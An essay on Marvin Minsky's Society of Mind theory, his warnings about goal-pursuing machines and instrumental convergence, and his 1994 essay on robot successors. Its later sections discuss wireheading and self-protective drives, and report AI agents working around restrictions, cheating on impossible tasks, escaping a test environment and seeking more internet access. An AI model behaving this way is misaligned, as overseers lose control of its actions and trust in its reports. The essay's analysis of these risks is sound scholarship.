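# Marvin Minsky on Minds and Machine Superintelligence, 1986 to 2006

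## The Society of Mind (1986) and its theory of thinking

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American mathematician and computer scientist who helped found artificial intelligence (AI), the field that tries to make machines do things people think require intelligence. As a graduate student he built SNARC, which the Academy of Achievement calls the first randomly wired neural network that could learn. His 1961 paper listed some fifteen or twenty problems that researchers would have to solve, and he recalled in an Academy of Achievement interview that the field took it as its standard. He co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and won the 1969 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, according to Closer To Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind*. With the mathematician Seymour Papert he published *Perceptrons* (1969), a study of what the simplest neural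 networks cannot do. In 1974 he proposed "frames", data structures that describe a familiar kind of thing or situation, with slots for the details.

Minsky spent much of his later career on a theory of how minds work, which he set out in *The Society of Mind* (1986) and developed in *The Emotion Machine* (2006). Over the same years he wrote and spoke about machines that might surpass people, sometimes as a danger and sometimes as humanity's heirs. The two interests already overlapped in his 1984 epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, where he warned about machines that pursue goals. Minsky notes in the *Glossary and Bibliography* of *The Society of Mind* that he adapted the book's section on consciousness from that epilogue.

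### Agents and agencies

The theory grew out of work on a robot. In the late 1960s Minsky, Papert and their students connected a mechanical hand and a television camera to a computer so that it could look at a structure of children's blocks and build a copy. The work took several years and hundreds of small programs. In *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003), the MIT researcher Push Singh credits this project with convincing Minsky that no single method would be enough. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape from the camera image alone; it also needed knowledge of which objects were likely to be there. The usual view in AI, which Allen Newell, a pioneer of problem-solving programs, had stated in 1962, was that a problem solver should be a single personality that carries one context with it wherever it goes. Minsky and Papert began to work out an alternative in the early 1970s and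 had a substantial draft of a joint book by 1976, but they gave it up because the ideas were not mature, and Minsky continued alone.

Minsky asks how intelligence can come from parts that have none. He answers that a mind consists of many small processes, which he calls agents, each doing something so simple that it needs no thought. In the glossary he defines an agent as any part of the mind simple enough to understand by itself, and an agency as a group of parts considered for what it accomplishes as a unit. An agent in this sense differs from a present-day "AI agent", which is a whole AI system that carries out tasks. Minsky also holds that whenever an agent turns out to need a complicated ability, the theorist must replace it with a group of simpler agents. Otherwise the theory would resemble the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a human player hidden inside.

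The worked example is Builder, an agent in the mind of a child making a tower. Builder switches on three other agents: Begin, which chooses a place for the tower; Add, which puts on a new block; and End, which decides whether the tower is high enough. Add switches on Find, Get and Put. Find relies on See. Get moves the hand and closes it on the block, and Put moves the hand to the top of the tower and lets go. Below these are further layers of agents, down to those that work the muscles of the arm and fingers.

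No agent in this chain knows how to build a tower. Builder looks skilled and even determined from outside, since it reaches out and takes its blocks back if someone removes them, but inside it has only a few switches that turn one another on and off. It runs through fixed steps until End stops it. It does not plan or assign jobs to agents, and it has no way of dealing with an accident. "As agent, it cannot know anything at all," Minsky writes, although as an agency it seems to know its job perfectly well.

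The agents' skill comes from how they are connected, so nobody could predict a tower just from a list of agents such as Find, Get and Put. Two agents can also work for each other at the same time instead of one commanding the other. To tell whether a scene holds two blocks or three, See may need Move to push the front block aside, while Move needs See to check that the path is clear. This is possible only if the agents have some temporary memory of what they were doing before they took on the second job.

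Even in this simple task, Find must avoid mistakes that no adult would think to warn against, such as picking a block that is already holding up the tower. Experience with such problems led Minsky to believe that common sense is more intricate than expertise. Programs solved hard problems in logic in 1956 and college calculus in 1961, each using no more than about a hundred facts, but researchers could not build robots that arranged blocks into simple towers until the 1970s. Minsky writes, "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." People overlook the difficulty of such skills because they learned them in infancy and now use them without attention.

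### Conflict, memory and goals

The same child likes to knock towers down, so Minsky adds an agent called Wrecker. Builder and Wrecker both come under Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals under a higher agent, Play. Play itself competes with Eat and Sleep. If Builder keeps adding blocks while Wrecker is ready to smash them, the two are too simple to negotiate. Minsky instead proposes a "principle of noncompromise": the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its own rivals. A stalemate over the tower weakens Play-with-Blocks, then Play, until Eat or Sleep takes over. The losing agents may stay active. Wrecker, no longer controlled by Play, needs only a moment to make the child kick the tower on the way to bed, and the child may keep building towers in its head while lying there.

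In Singh's more constructive reading of the principle, a mental manager responds to the deadlock by bringing in a third agent with a different view of the problem. Minsky's glossary is compatible with this reading, since control passes to "another, independent agency". In the child's case, though, Sleep takes over because it has grown strong, not because it understands the problem any better, and the question of the tower's height remains unresolved.

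In Minsky's account of memory, people keep what they learn close to the agents that learned it, rather than in a storeroom. They do this through "K-lines" (short for knowledge-lines). A K-line is a wire-like agent that attaches itself to whichever agents are active when a person solves a problem or has a good idea. Turning it on later reactivates those agents and puts the mind into something like its earlier state. Minsky borrows an illustration from his student Kenneth Haase, in which a person smears their hands with red paint before repairing a bicycle. Every tool they use gets a red mark, so next time they can take out all the red tools at the start. If they use other colours for other jobs, some tools will end up with several marks.

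An old solution never fits a new problem exactly, so Minsky refines the K-line, as Muco (2015) summarises in *The Society of Mind*, a set of MIT course slides. The K-line attaches firmly to agents at one level of detail and only weakly to those above and below it. The weak links serve as default assumptions, which are overridden when the new case differs. Most agents share no language, but K-lines let them work together because an agent that turns on a K-line does not have to describe anything to the agents at the other end.

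Minsky held that a machine made of switches can also pursue a goal, using a definition he took from Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon. A "difference-engine" contains a description of a desired situation and subagents that respond to differences between it and the actual one. Each subagent acts to reduce the difference that activated it. Persistence is not enough to show that something has a goal, since a ball rolling downhill also gets around obstacles. By this definition, Builder wants a tower only if it contains something like a description of one. Several agencies in one person can also have different goals without the person knowing it.

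Minsky had faced the question of how such a system should learn from success in practice, with a machine called SNARC. It consisted of forty agents with more or less random connections, and after each success a reward made every agent more likely to arouse the same neighbours again. The machine soon learned to get through easy mazes while avoiding a predator. It failed in complicated mazes because the same agent might suggest a good direction at one moment and a bad one at the next, and the reward strengthened both. Minsky compares two remedies through the story of a salesman who wins a large order for radios his firm does not have in stock. A "local" scheme rewards him because he did what his manager asked. A "global" scheme rewards only what served the firm's final goal, so it gives him nothing. The local scheme learns faster, but Minsky recommends the global one where mistakes are very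 dangerous, although it needs machinery that can trace which actions contributed to the goal.

### Suppressors, censors and B-brains

Every problem-solving method sometimes fails, so a mind also needs to know what to avoid. Minsky divides this work between two kinds of agent. A suppressor waits until a bad idea has formed, then blocks the action that would follow. A censor acts earlier, on the states of mind that usually lead to the idea, so that it never forms. If they could speak, in the wording Muco gives, a suppressor would say "Stop thinking that!" and a censor "Don't even begin to think that!" Minsky later illustrated the difference in *Correctors, Suppressors, and Censors*, a section of *The Emotion Machine*. When a person considers moving a finger into a flame, a suppressor vetoes the movement. A censor prevents the idea from occurring to the person.

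Minsky suspected that censor-like agents make up most of human memory. In the *Glossary and Bibliography* he traces the idea to Freud and supposes that experimental psychologists ignored it because it is hard to study what people do not think. His own estimate is hard to test for the same reason. His best indirect evidence is humour. As Singh explains it, a person who laughs at a joke may be learning to recognise another way that ordinary reasoning goes wrong.

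Censors deal with particular mistakes. For faults that can occur in any kind of thinking, Minsky proposes the B-brain, a part of the brain connected to another part, the A-brain, but not to the outside world. A B-brain works like a manager who does not understand the staff's work but can see when they are repeating themselves or getting lost in pointless detail. Minsky thinks confusion can be useful, because someone who notices it can stop, ask what the aim was, and change either the aim or the description of the problem. Since the B-brain does not need to understand the A-brain's work, it can detect when the A-brain is going round in circles but not when it is moving smoothly toward a bad result.

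### No single self in charge

No agent in this scheme is permanently in charge. Minsky argues that a mind need not have a highest centre of control, since people settle some inner conflicts by appeal to a higher agency and never resolve others. He rejects the idea of a self that acts as a puppeteer inside the head and does a person's feeling and choosing. Such a puppeteer would leave the rest of the mind without a purpose, and it would be unnecessary if the rest of the mind could do that work. For Minsky, what people call the Self is a collection of ideas that a mind has about itself, including images of what it is like and ideals of what it ought to be.

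Someone who changed aims at every impulse would never finish a long plan, and self-ideals slow such changes down. But one part of a mind cannot simply give orders to the others. Minsky describes how, when he was bored and sleepy over a problem, he imagined that a rival he calls Professor Challenger was about to solve it. Annoyance kept him working, even though the real Challenger had never been interested in that kind of problem. In the theory's terms, Work used Anger to hold off Sleep, and it needed a fantasy to do so because the mind has no direct switch. Minsky supposes that evolution removed such switches. He argues that if Work could turn off Sleep at will, it would soon wear out the body, and that a species able to switch off hunger or pain would quickly die out, but he offers no biological evidence for this history.

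### Pleasure control and wireheading

Minsky applies the same reasoning to pleasure in section 6.13, "Self-Knowledge Is Dangerous". He grants that knowing how it works might well help a mind that wants to improve itself, but says the knowledge could as easily help it wreck itself. Pleasure ordinarily helps people learn, and without variety it wears off and they get bored. Minsky holds that every learning machine needs some protection of this kind, because otherwise it could repeat one activity for ever. A mind that could deliberately control its pleasure system could have the pleasure of success without succeeding at anything. "And that would be the end of everything," he writes. He has little doubt that people would be tempted, since they already risk changing their personalities through drugs, meditation and even conversation.

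People are protected from changing their own ideals partly because they cannot see into their own minds. Even if they could, they would find it hard to alter the agents that shaped those ideals in infancy, and Minsky thinks this is fortunate. A person can reverse an ordinary change of mind if it leads to a bad result. But someone whose ideals change also loses the standard by which they would have judged the result bad, so nothing prompts them to change back.

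Other parts of the book strengthen the argument. In Minsky's account, pleasure makes rival goals seem small, so the competition that normally unseats a dominant agency might fail in this case. In the later section *Enjoying Discomfort*, he observes that most problems belong to larger ones, which is why ambitious people soon turn from a success to the next source of discontent: "Nothing would get done if we succumbed to satisfaction." The argument's doubtful step is the assumption that a mind able to press the switch would press it. On Minsky's theory, a person is many agencies with different goals, and the same section describes people who seek out awkwardness and mistakes in order to learn a new skill. Agencies concerned with real results might block the one that reaches for the switch. Whether they would succeed depends on the strength of each agency, which Minsky gives no way to work out.

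AI researchers later discussed a similar problem as "wireheading", a word that recalls experiments of the 1950s in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. An AI system that learns to obtain a reward signal might find that it can get more reward by tampering with the signal than by doing the task. Minsky's remark about every learning machine shows that he did not mean his argument for humans alone. The mind he describes stops accomplishing anything, but in the later version the system may remain very active, because it would have a reason to prevent people from restoring the old signal or switching it off. Its builders also cannot count on the natural protection Minsky describes, since a capable program may be able to read and change the files that determine its reward.

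### Reception and attempts to build it

The book reached a wide audience. Minsky said in an interview for Web of Stories that people all over the world had told him it changed their lives, and he credited this first to its short chapters, most of which had one main idea. The format also drew criticism. The blogger dyb (2026), in *Minsky Society of Mind at 40*, counts 270 essays with no experiments, equations or data, and adds that the reviewers in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1991 read the book as philosophy, not science.

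That is too simple for at least one of the four reviews. According to Singh, M. Dyer used his to propose other ways of representing frames in neural networks, which is the sort of disagreement people have about something they expect to build. Minsky's published response also discussed mechanisms. He explained that he had reused the words "agent" and "agency" because English has no standard way to separate the outside view of a process from the inside view. He also proposed that one agency could pass a complicated idea to another by sending a series of signals, which the receiver would use to rebuild the idea in its own terms.

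The critics have a good case about the evidence. Minsky argues mostly from everyday examples, and though he draws on his experience with SNARC and the block-building robot, he reports no measurements from either. He had already answered the complaint about missing detail in a 1977 paper that Singh quotes, saying that the details of a theory miss the point if machines that use it cannot be made to think. By that standard, the test of the book is whether anyone can build what it describes.

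Singh wrote his review partly to help people who wanted to implement the theory. He found that few had tried, partly because Minsky had scattered the more mechanical parts through the text. Some of those parts were definite enough to work with. Newell, Shaw and Simon's problem solver had implemented the difference-engine long before the book. K-lines, which Minsky first described in 1980, led directly to a technique called derivational analogy, in which a program retrieves the whole record of how it solved an earlier problem, including failed attempts, and applies it to a new one. In his 2001 master's thesis at MIT, R. A. Hearn used several of Minsky's mechanisms to direct a simulated robot, and he then developed a programming language that has K-lines as a basic element. Even so, Singh knew of no literal implementation of K-lines as Minsky described them.

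The larger design had fared worse. Cyc, a database of more than a million commonsense facts and rules, had divisions that resemble agencies, but it mostly covered the outside world, which an A-brain handles, and had far less about thinking itself. "Blackboard" systems, in which specialist programs read and write in a shared workspace, had never reached the scale of hundreds or thousands of specialists. Newell's own theory of the mind, Soar, which looks for the smallest set of mechanisms that will support all thinking, went through a series of working versions, while the Society of Mind had none. Singh, who admired the book, thought it had come too early, when few researchers could take in so many subfields at once. But the book's main claim is about how a great many different mechanisms work together, and Minsky left much of that for others to work out. Programs that use only one or two of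 the mechanisms lend the claim little support.

### Teams of whole AI systems

Developers now often set language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, to work in teams, with some criticising what others produce. dyb thinks such teams vindicate the shape of Minsky's theory, though not its mechanisms, because the group does things that no member could do alone. The likeness is limited, because each model can already read, plan and argue, and could attempt the whole task by itself, while Minsky's theory rules out intelligent parts. Singh similarly warns about comparing the theory with human communities, since people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are highly specialised.

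The models in a team also share a language, whereas most pairs of agents in Minsky's society cannot communicate at all. The simpler two agents are, the less likely it is that anything could translate between them, because they have too few meanings in common. An experiment with a team of models can show how the division of labour affects the result, but not where the members' intelligence comes from, which is what Minsky wanted to know.

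The simple numerical units inside a single neural network are nearer to what Minsky had in mind, and he saw the connection. In the *Glossary and Bibliography* he writes that the simplest perceptrons cannot do much alone but can do far more in societies, where some learn to recognise relations among the patterns that others have recognised. This is a fair description of a network with several layers. But one general training procedure adjusts all the units of such a network, whereas Minsky expected a mind to need hundreds of different mechanisms, each with its own way of representing the world.

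## Warnings about machines that pursue goals, 1984 to 1990

Well before he published a theory of how people or machines might think, Minsky expected machines to overtake people. In the September 1966 issue of *Scientific American*, he called it unreasonable to suppose that machines could become "nearly as intelligent as we are and then stop", or that people would always be able to compete with them. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke quoted the passage in *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968). *Scientific American*'s fifty-year retrospective, *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, reprints more of the surrounding argument.

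Minsky's reason was that a program with a model of its own workings, and some ability to recognise an improvement, could apply its problem-solving power to improving itself. The programs of 1966 could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. He expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin once that changed. He left open whether people could keep control of the results, "assuming that we would want to", a phrase Clarke found ominous.

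The British mathematician I. J. Good had described the same kind of runaway improvement in 1959, as Luke Muehlhauser records in his timeline of early ideas about AI risk, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Good added that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Minsky did not discuss the machines' aims in this passage, but he took up the subject in the 1980s.

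### The afterword to *True Names*

Vinge's *True Names*, first published in 1981, is about hackers who meet inside a simulated world and hide their real identities from one another. Minsky wrote an afterword for a new edition in 1984. His reworked version, dated October of that year, is titled *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (Minsky, 1984). It begins with how people cope with things they do not understand. Someone can use a completely unfamiliar kind of door if it has a knob and an EXIT sign. Similarly, a computer icon shows what a program is for without showing how it works.

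Minsky expected programming to change in the same way. People would stop writing out procedures step by step and would express what they wanted "in terms, or gestures, or examples", and immense programs able to understand their intentions would write the code. Programmers who ask a language model for code in plain English now work in much this way. Minsky then discussed the dangers.

One danger is that a servant left to choose its own methods may pick one that its master would have ruled out. The more methods it can choose from, the likelier this is, and the master may not notice until it is "too late to turn back". Minsky illustrates the danger with old tales. In *The Monkey's Paw*, by W. W. Jacobs, a couple wish for money and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. A servant can cause such harm without ill will, though Minsky allows that it might misinterpret a goal maliciously.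 Nor does it need great intelligence. The broom in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* floods the house just by fetching water. There is no easy remedy, because the freedom to choose methods is what makes such a servant useful, and a user who specified every permitted step would be back to programming.

Minsky also warned of self-deception, drawing on his theory of mind. He denied that minds contain a self with "pure and unmixed wishes". People who say they know what they want but can't express it clearly enough are assuming such a self, so better languages for stating intentions would not solve the problem. In the child with the blocks, the agents Builder and Wrecker are at odds, and no further agent holds the child's real wish about the tower. A machine ordered to do what the child wants would have to side with one of them or strike some balance, and either way it would decide something that the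 child had not decided.

This is a problem for a proposal that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his collaborators made decades later. They suggested building machines that are uncertain what people want and therefore let people switch them off, reasoning that the person knows the goal best. On Minsky's view, the person may not know it either, because there may be no single goal. His point is strongest for broad requests, such as running a household or a country, and weaker for catastrophes, since hardly any agency in an ordinary mind has the goal of flooding the house.

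Minsky said "the ultimate risk" comes when people design goal-achieving programs that make themselves more and more powerful. He thought people would be tempted by laziness as well as ambition, because such a program could also spare them the effort of working out their own desires. He asked whether a person given three wishes by a genie wouldn't use the first to find out what they wanted most. If machines had that much power, he warned, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for them to place their goals ahead of ours.

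Minsky's examples come from fiction, and they differ more than he acknowledges. The robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* are ordered to protect people and do so by taking over their lives. HAL, the computer in Clarke's *2001*, decides that its makers cannot properly appreciate the mission they gave it. The Mailman in *True Names* has ambitions of its own that nobody chose for it. Minsky does not explain how a design accident would lead a machine either to take its assigned goal too far or to develop its own goals.

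Other writers had already given part of an explanation. Muehlhauser lists the afterword among works related to Williamson's 1947 story. He finds a further idea in Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which a self-improving program seeks resources and its own survival as subgoals, because they help it achieve its other goals. The evidence that Minsky had the same idea comes from a conversation.

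### The machine that plays perfect chess

Minsky chaired the doctoral committee of K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular nanotechnology. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) recalls two examples that Minsky gave in about 1990. An infant who wants a drink of water learns language as a subgoal, and a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of turning the universe's resources into computers.

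A subgoal can be far larger than the goal it serves. An infant who wants water finds that words bring it, and ends up learning a whole language. Similarly, a machine given a goal as small as playing chess could adopt much larger subgoals to achieve it, so the goal is not safe just because chess is only a game.

A perfect chess player never makes a move that turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. To guarantee this, a machine has to follow every possible move and reply to the end of the game, or find a proof that makes this unnecessary. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, which gives 400 positions. If each further half-move (one player's turn) multiplies the positions by *b*, then looking *d* half-moves ahead takes about *b*<sup>*d*</sup> steps. Looking one half-move further in the same time takes *b* times as much hardware, so if *b* is 20, looking three further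 takes 8,000 times as much. Programs can slow this growth by skipping many lines of play that cannot affect the result, but they cannot stop it.

Chess is finite, so a complete solution exists, and a machine that had it would need no more computers. Until then, more computers bring the machine closer to its goal, and nothing in that goal gives it a reason not to take them.

A machine can instead have a goal that only requires it to do well enough. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a machine that only has to win such a match gains nothing from more hardware once it can do so. *Are mathematicians in jeopardy* (2011), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, stresses that Deep Blue made mistakes, lost games and never had to solve chess. The post proposes that IBM build a mathematician to the same imperfect standard, and imagines a news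 story from February 2026 about the machine's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Let *p*(*R*) be the chance that a machine reaches its goal with *R* computers. A machine built only to maximise *p* will take another computer whenever that raises *p* at all. If its designers also subtract a penalty *c* for each computer, so that it maximises *p*(*R*) − *cR*, it stops when the next computer would add less than *c* to *p*. The designers then have to set *c* to reflect everything people would lose if the machine took the computer or the materials to make it. To do that, they would need the clear statement of human wishes that Minsky thought people were deceiving themselves about.

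The evidence for the chess remark is thin. Drexler published it about twenty-five years after the conversation, in a report that takes a recent book on superintelligence as its starting point, and he paraphrases Minsky instead of quoting him. Later arguments may have made the remark more pointed in his memory. In its favour, he can place it among other things they discussed. He remembers that around the same time he outlined strategies to Minsky for managing untrustworthy AI systems. Minsky suggested that he write them up, but he put it off. The report he eventually wrote favours specialised problem-solvers that return answers using the computing resources people assign to them, so a chess machine of that kind would be limited to the computers it had.

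### The Riemann hypothesis story

A better-known story has the same structure. An AI is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, and it turns the Earth, or the whole solar system, into computers to get enough computing power. Russell and Peter Norvig tell the story in the 2003 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in a sentence that begins "Marvin Minsky once suggested" and names no publication.

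The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already published the story in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), where he calls it the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" and does not credit Minsky. The story is not in the "Society of Mind" version of the afterword and has not been found in any other text by Minsky. Minsky may well have told it aloud, as he did the chess remark, or the chess example may have turned into a mathematical one as people repeated it.

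Yudkowsky analyses the story as a subgoal "stomping" on the goal it should serve. One of the two ways he considers this could happen is that an AI that cares about people might not look far enough ahead to notice what its plan would do to them. He thinks a crude check would catch this, with the AI spending much more effort working out the consequences of any plan that affects a large amount of matter. He also thinks an AI able to rebuild the solar system should be clever enough to see that doing so would harm people.

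Alternatively, the designers might make the proof the AI's only final goal, which Yudkowsky thinks would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". A person wants the proof for the sake of something else, and not badly enough to kill six billion people. Designers who give the AI only the task leave out that context. This account is more precise than Minsky's talk of misinterpreted goals, because the AI fully understands its instruction but lacks the reasons people had for giving it.

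### Instrumental convergence

Goals as different as chess and number theory can both lead a system to seek more computers. The thesis that very different final goals lead to the same subgoals is now called instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky called it "convergent subgoals" in 2001, and he saw that small benefits would not protect anyone. Converting the whole solar system might improve the result only minutely, but a system that places no value on what is already there (*c* = 0 in the notation above) would still do it. He also noted that the thesis has a limit, because a system with a once-off goal, which no later event can undo, has no further use for its own existence after reaching that goal.

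Steve Omohundro developed the idea into a systematic argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which opens with a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, he argues, the robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. Minsky's remark covers only the acquisition of resources. Omohundro added self-protection, self-improvement and the protection of existing goals, and derived them all from the assumption that a system chooses the actions that best promote its goals. For example, the robot would win few or no chess games if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal, so it would resist both. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers specifically counteract them.

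The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes convergence from another claim on which the danger depends, the orthogonality thesis. He defends it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and it holds that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. If the thesis were false, people could hope that a machine able to rebuild the solar system would also realise that chess is not a good enough reason to do so.

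In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom then considers whether a limited goal would help. Suppose a machine has to make exactly a million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so if it maximises its chance of success, it has a reason to keep acquiring the means to count again. A limited goal therefore also has to specify how much certainty is enough.

Critics object that these arguments describe only a mind that maximises a single goal, and that intelligence may be more like a process of growth in which goals change. Minsky's own theory gives this objection some support. The machine in his chess remark has no competing agencies, but in a society of agencies, chess would have to compete with everything else the mind was doing, and sooner or later another agency would take over.

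Defenders of the thesis reply that it requires only a system that plans towards goals over a fairly long time, not a perfect maximiser. They add that developers have strong commercial reasons to build such a system, because customers pay for finished tasks. This is a good reply, but it makes convergence a matter of degree. People have to observe a particular system to find out how strongly it tends to acquire resources or protect itself, because nobody can deduce that from the thesis alone.

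### Evidence from 2026

In the Riemann hypothesis story, the machine goes after the Earth's resources because it is short of computing power. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, reported a real attempt at the problem, in which a member of staff asked Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". Claude did not succeed, but it proved a lesser theorem on a related problem. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the Riemann zeta function's zeros lie where the hypothesis puts them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

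On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a full proof with Claude. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he released no ordinary paper. He released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed a separate check on the University of Waterloo's servers.

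The proof shows that the story was wrong about one premise, that the problem would need a planet's worth of computers. It does not refute the reasoning about subgoals, because Claude was working with a mathematician and was not a machine with the proof as its only final goal and the power to seize whatever would help. A proof is also close to the one-time goals for which Yudkowsky made an exception, and a proof checker leaves much less room for doubt than a count of paperclips. Perfect chess would be a harder test, because more computing would keep improving the result.

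Yudkowsky drew a different warning from the event. In a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says people had named the hypothesis in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods to carry over to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Minsky raised this concern in 1966, and it does not depend on the subgoal story. Mowshowitz heads one part of the post "Being Alive Should Not Much Reassure You". That is right as far as the story goes, because someone who believed it would also have expected to survive a proof by a system too weak to carry out the rest of the plot.

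Everyday work with AI agents gives better evidence about means and ends. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal effect on the outside world. They fit Minsky's warning about leaving the choice of means to a servant. After more serious incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic concluded that its models had kept to the exercises it gave them throughout, had never tried to conceal evidence, and had in some cases tried to stop. The models pursued the goals they were given but did so in the wrong way, which does not resemble a system building up power for later use.

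An incident at OpenAI is a closer example. In August 2026 researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated a large group of AI agents whose test tasks had, by mistake, no legitimate solution. The agents had coordinated to cheat and had broken out of their test environment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in an interview the following month that they had also worked hard to get better internet access because it might help the group. This is the pattern of the chess remark on a very small scale, since the agents sought a resource before they had a definite use for it. But the impossible tasks gave them an unusually strong reason to look for other means, so the incident doesn't show how often agents behave this way when their tasks are possible.

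## "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" (1994)

Minsky (1994) welcomed machine successors most fully in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, published in *Scientific American* in October 1994, about four years after the chess remark. He started with the limits of medicine, ended by calling robots humanity's children, and included almost no warnings.

### From worn-out bodies to replaced brains

Minsky cites estimates from the pathologist Roy Walford that the average life span rose from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75 in the 1990s, but the longest lives still ended near 115. He attributes this limit to natural selection, which favours early reproduction and does little for adults whose young no longer need them. For example, one species of octopus stops eating after it spawns, and then starves. If researchers remove a certain gland, it keeps eating and lives twice as long.

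Even if every disease were cured, bodies would still wear out. Each cell runs thousands of chemical processes that sometimes go wrong at random, and to repair large-scale damage a body would need a catalogue of which cells belong where. Minsky thinks no such catalogue could evolve, because a species that corrected all its errors would stop mutating and could no longer adapt. However, an animal could repair its body cells while its eggs and sperm went on mutating. Minsky's argument does not depend on this claim about evolution, because he describes hearts as pumps and muscles as motors, and people can replace organs that fail.

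Someone who exchanged their brain for another would lose the knowledge that makes them who they are, so Minsky proposes replacing it gradually. Surgeons might put new cells into worn-out regions, and the rest of the brain could retrain them, since it probably stores each piece of knowledge in several places. Later, engineers could attach new devices through millions of tiny electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves that joins the brain's two halves. Eventually people would replace every part and become machines.

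Minsky wants this for the sake of wisdom as well as long life. He suspects that human intellect has reached a plateau, and asks whether Einstein was a better scientist than Archimedes, or whether any recent playwright has surpassed Shakespeare. These comparisons are weak evidence about the limits of brains, because people also advance by building on one another's work, and Minsky describes the sciences as growing systems that help people understand things. His more modest claim, that any single brain can learn only so much, is easier to accept.

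If people become machines by small steps, there is no moment at which machines replace them. Minsky therefore sees little sense in talking about "us" and "them". He prefers the attitude of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who called future intelligent machines our "mind-children".

### The calculations

Minsky supports the plan with arithmetic that is mostly correct. If a brain-like machine has a trillion components, a million construction machines that each add a thousand parts a second would finish it in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Later in the essay, though, he says the brain has around a hundred trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. At one part per synapse, the same machines would take about 28 hours.

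Minsky expects nanotechnology to produce these machines by putting each atom exactly where the builder wants it. If a part contained a million atoms, a machine adding a thousand parts a second would have to place a billion atoms a second. Slower machines could do the job if there were enough of them, and Minsky proposes having them copy themselves. If an assembler copies itself in a week and every copy does the same, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> assemblers after *n* weeks. There would be about a million in 20 weeks and a billion in 30, well within the year he allows.

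Minsky says the builders would also need to know how each synapse relates to the two cells it connects and how it responds to the chemicals around it. But he argues that biological systems tolerate variation in their smaller parts, so a copy has to reproduce only the effects that matter to other parts. Someone would still have to discover which effects those are, and he doesn't estimate how long that would take.

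Minsky cites a review of memory experiments by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research to show how little a person knows. People in these experiments never learned and retained more than about 2 bits a second for any extended period. Twelve hours a day at that rate for a hundred years comes to 3.15 billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. The experiments tested memory for things like text, pictures and nonsense syllables. Minsky has no figures for skills such as skiing, but sees no reason why they should be different. The small total does not make a brain easier to copy, because it comes to one bit for about every 30,000 synapses, and an engineer who did not know which synapses held the information would have to copy them all.

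Finally, Minsky suggests that mind-children could think a million times faster than people, fitting a year's worth of thought into half a minute and 114 years' worth into an hour. He bases the factor on how much faster events happen in computer chips than in brain cells. That difference does not establish how fast a machine would think, because a brain's synapses all work at once and a machine that handled them one after another would lose the advantage. A faster mind would also have to wait for the rest of the world, so an hour-long experiment would seem to it to last a lifetime.

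### "The Failures of Ethics"

In a closing section with the same title as the essay, Minsky says that no popular ethical system can cope even with the questions people already face, such as how many people should live on Earth and what sorts of people they should be. He says mind-children would raise more questions, including what they should know, how many of them people should make and who should decide their attributes. He leaves all these questions open. He also criticizes traditional ethics for treating individuals as the only things of value and neglecting larger beings such as cultures and sciences.

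The essay's only caution about control comes earlier, where Minsky imagines fields of self-copying factories. He says people must "always take care" with things that might be able to reproduce themselves, and he includes people among those things, but he does not say what kind of care he means.

While preparing the essay, Minsky presented his ideas to several groups and polled them informally. At least three quarters of the people seemed to think that lives were already too long. They expected to be bored or to outlive their friends. He suspected that they secretly felt they did not deserve more time, and he worried that people so resigned to death might be dangerous because they had little to lose. His scientist friends, by contrast, said they could use many centuries. He gives neither the number of people nor the wording of his questions, so the polls are weak evidence of what the public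 thinks. But they are awkward for him, because longer life was one of the main things he was offering and most of the people he asked did not want it.

He thought one of their objections was sounder, that the old must die so that the young can clear away worn-out ideas. He replied that if human intellect is near its limit, new generations will not reach the larger ideas either. That reply depends on the limit being near, and he had little evidence that it is.

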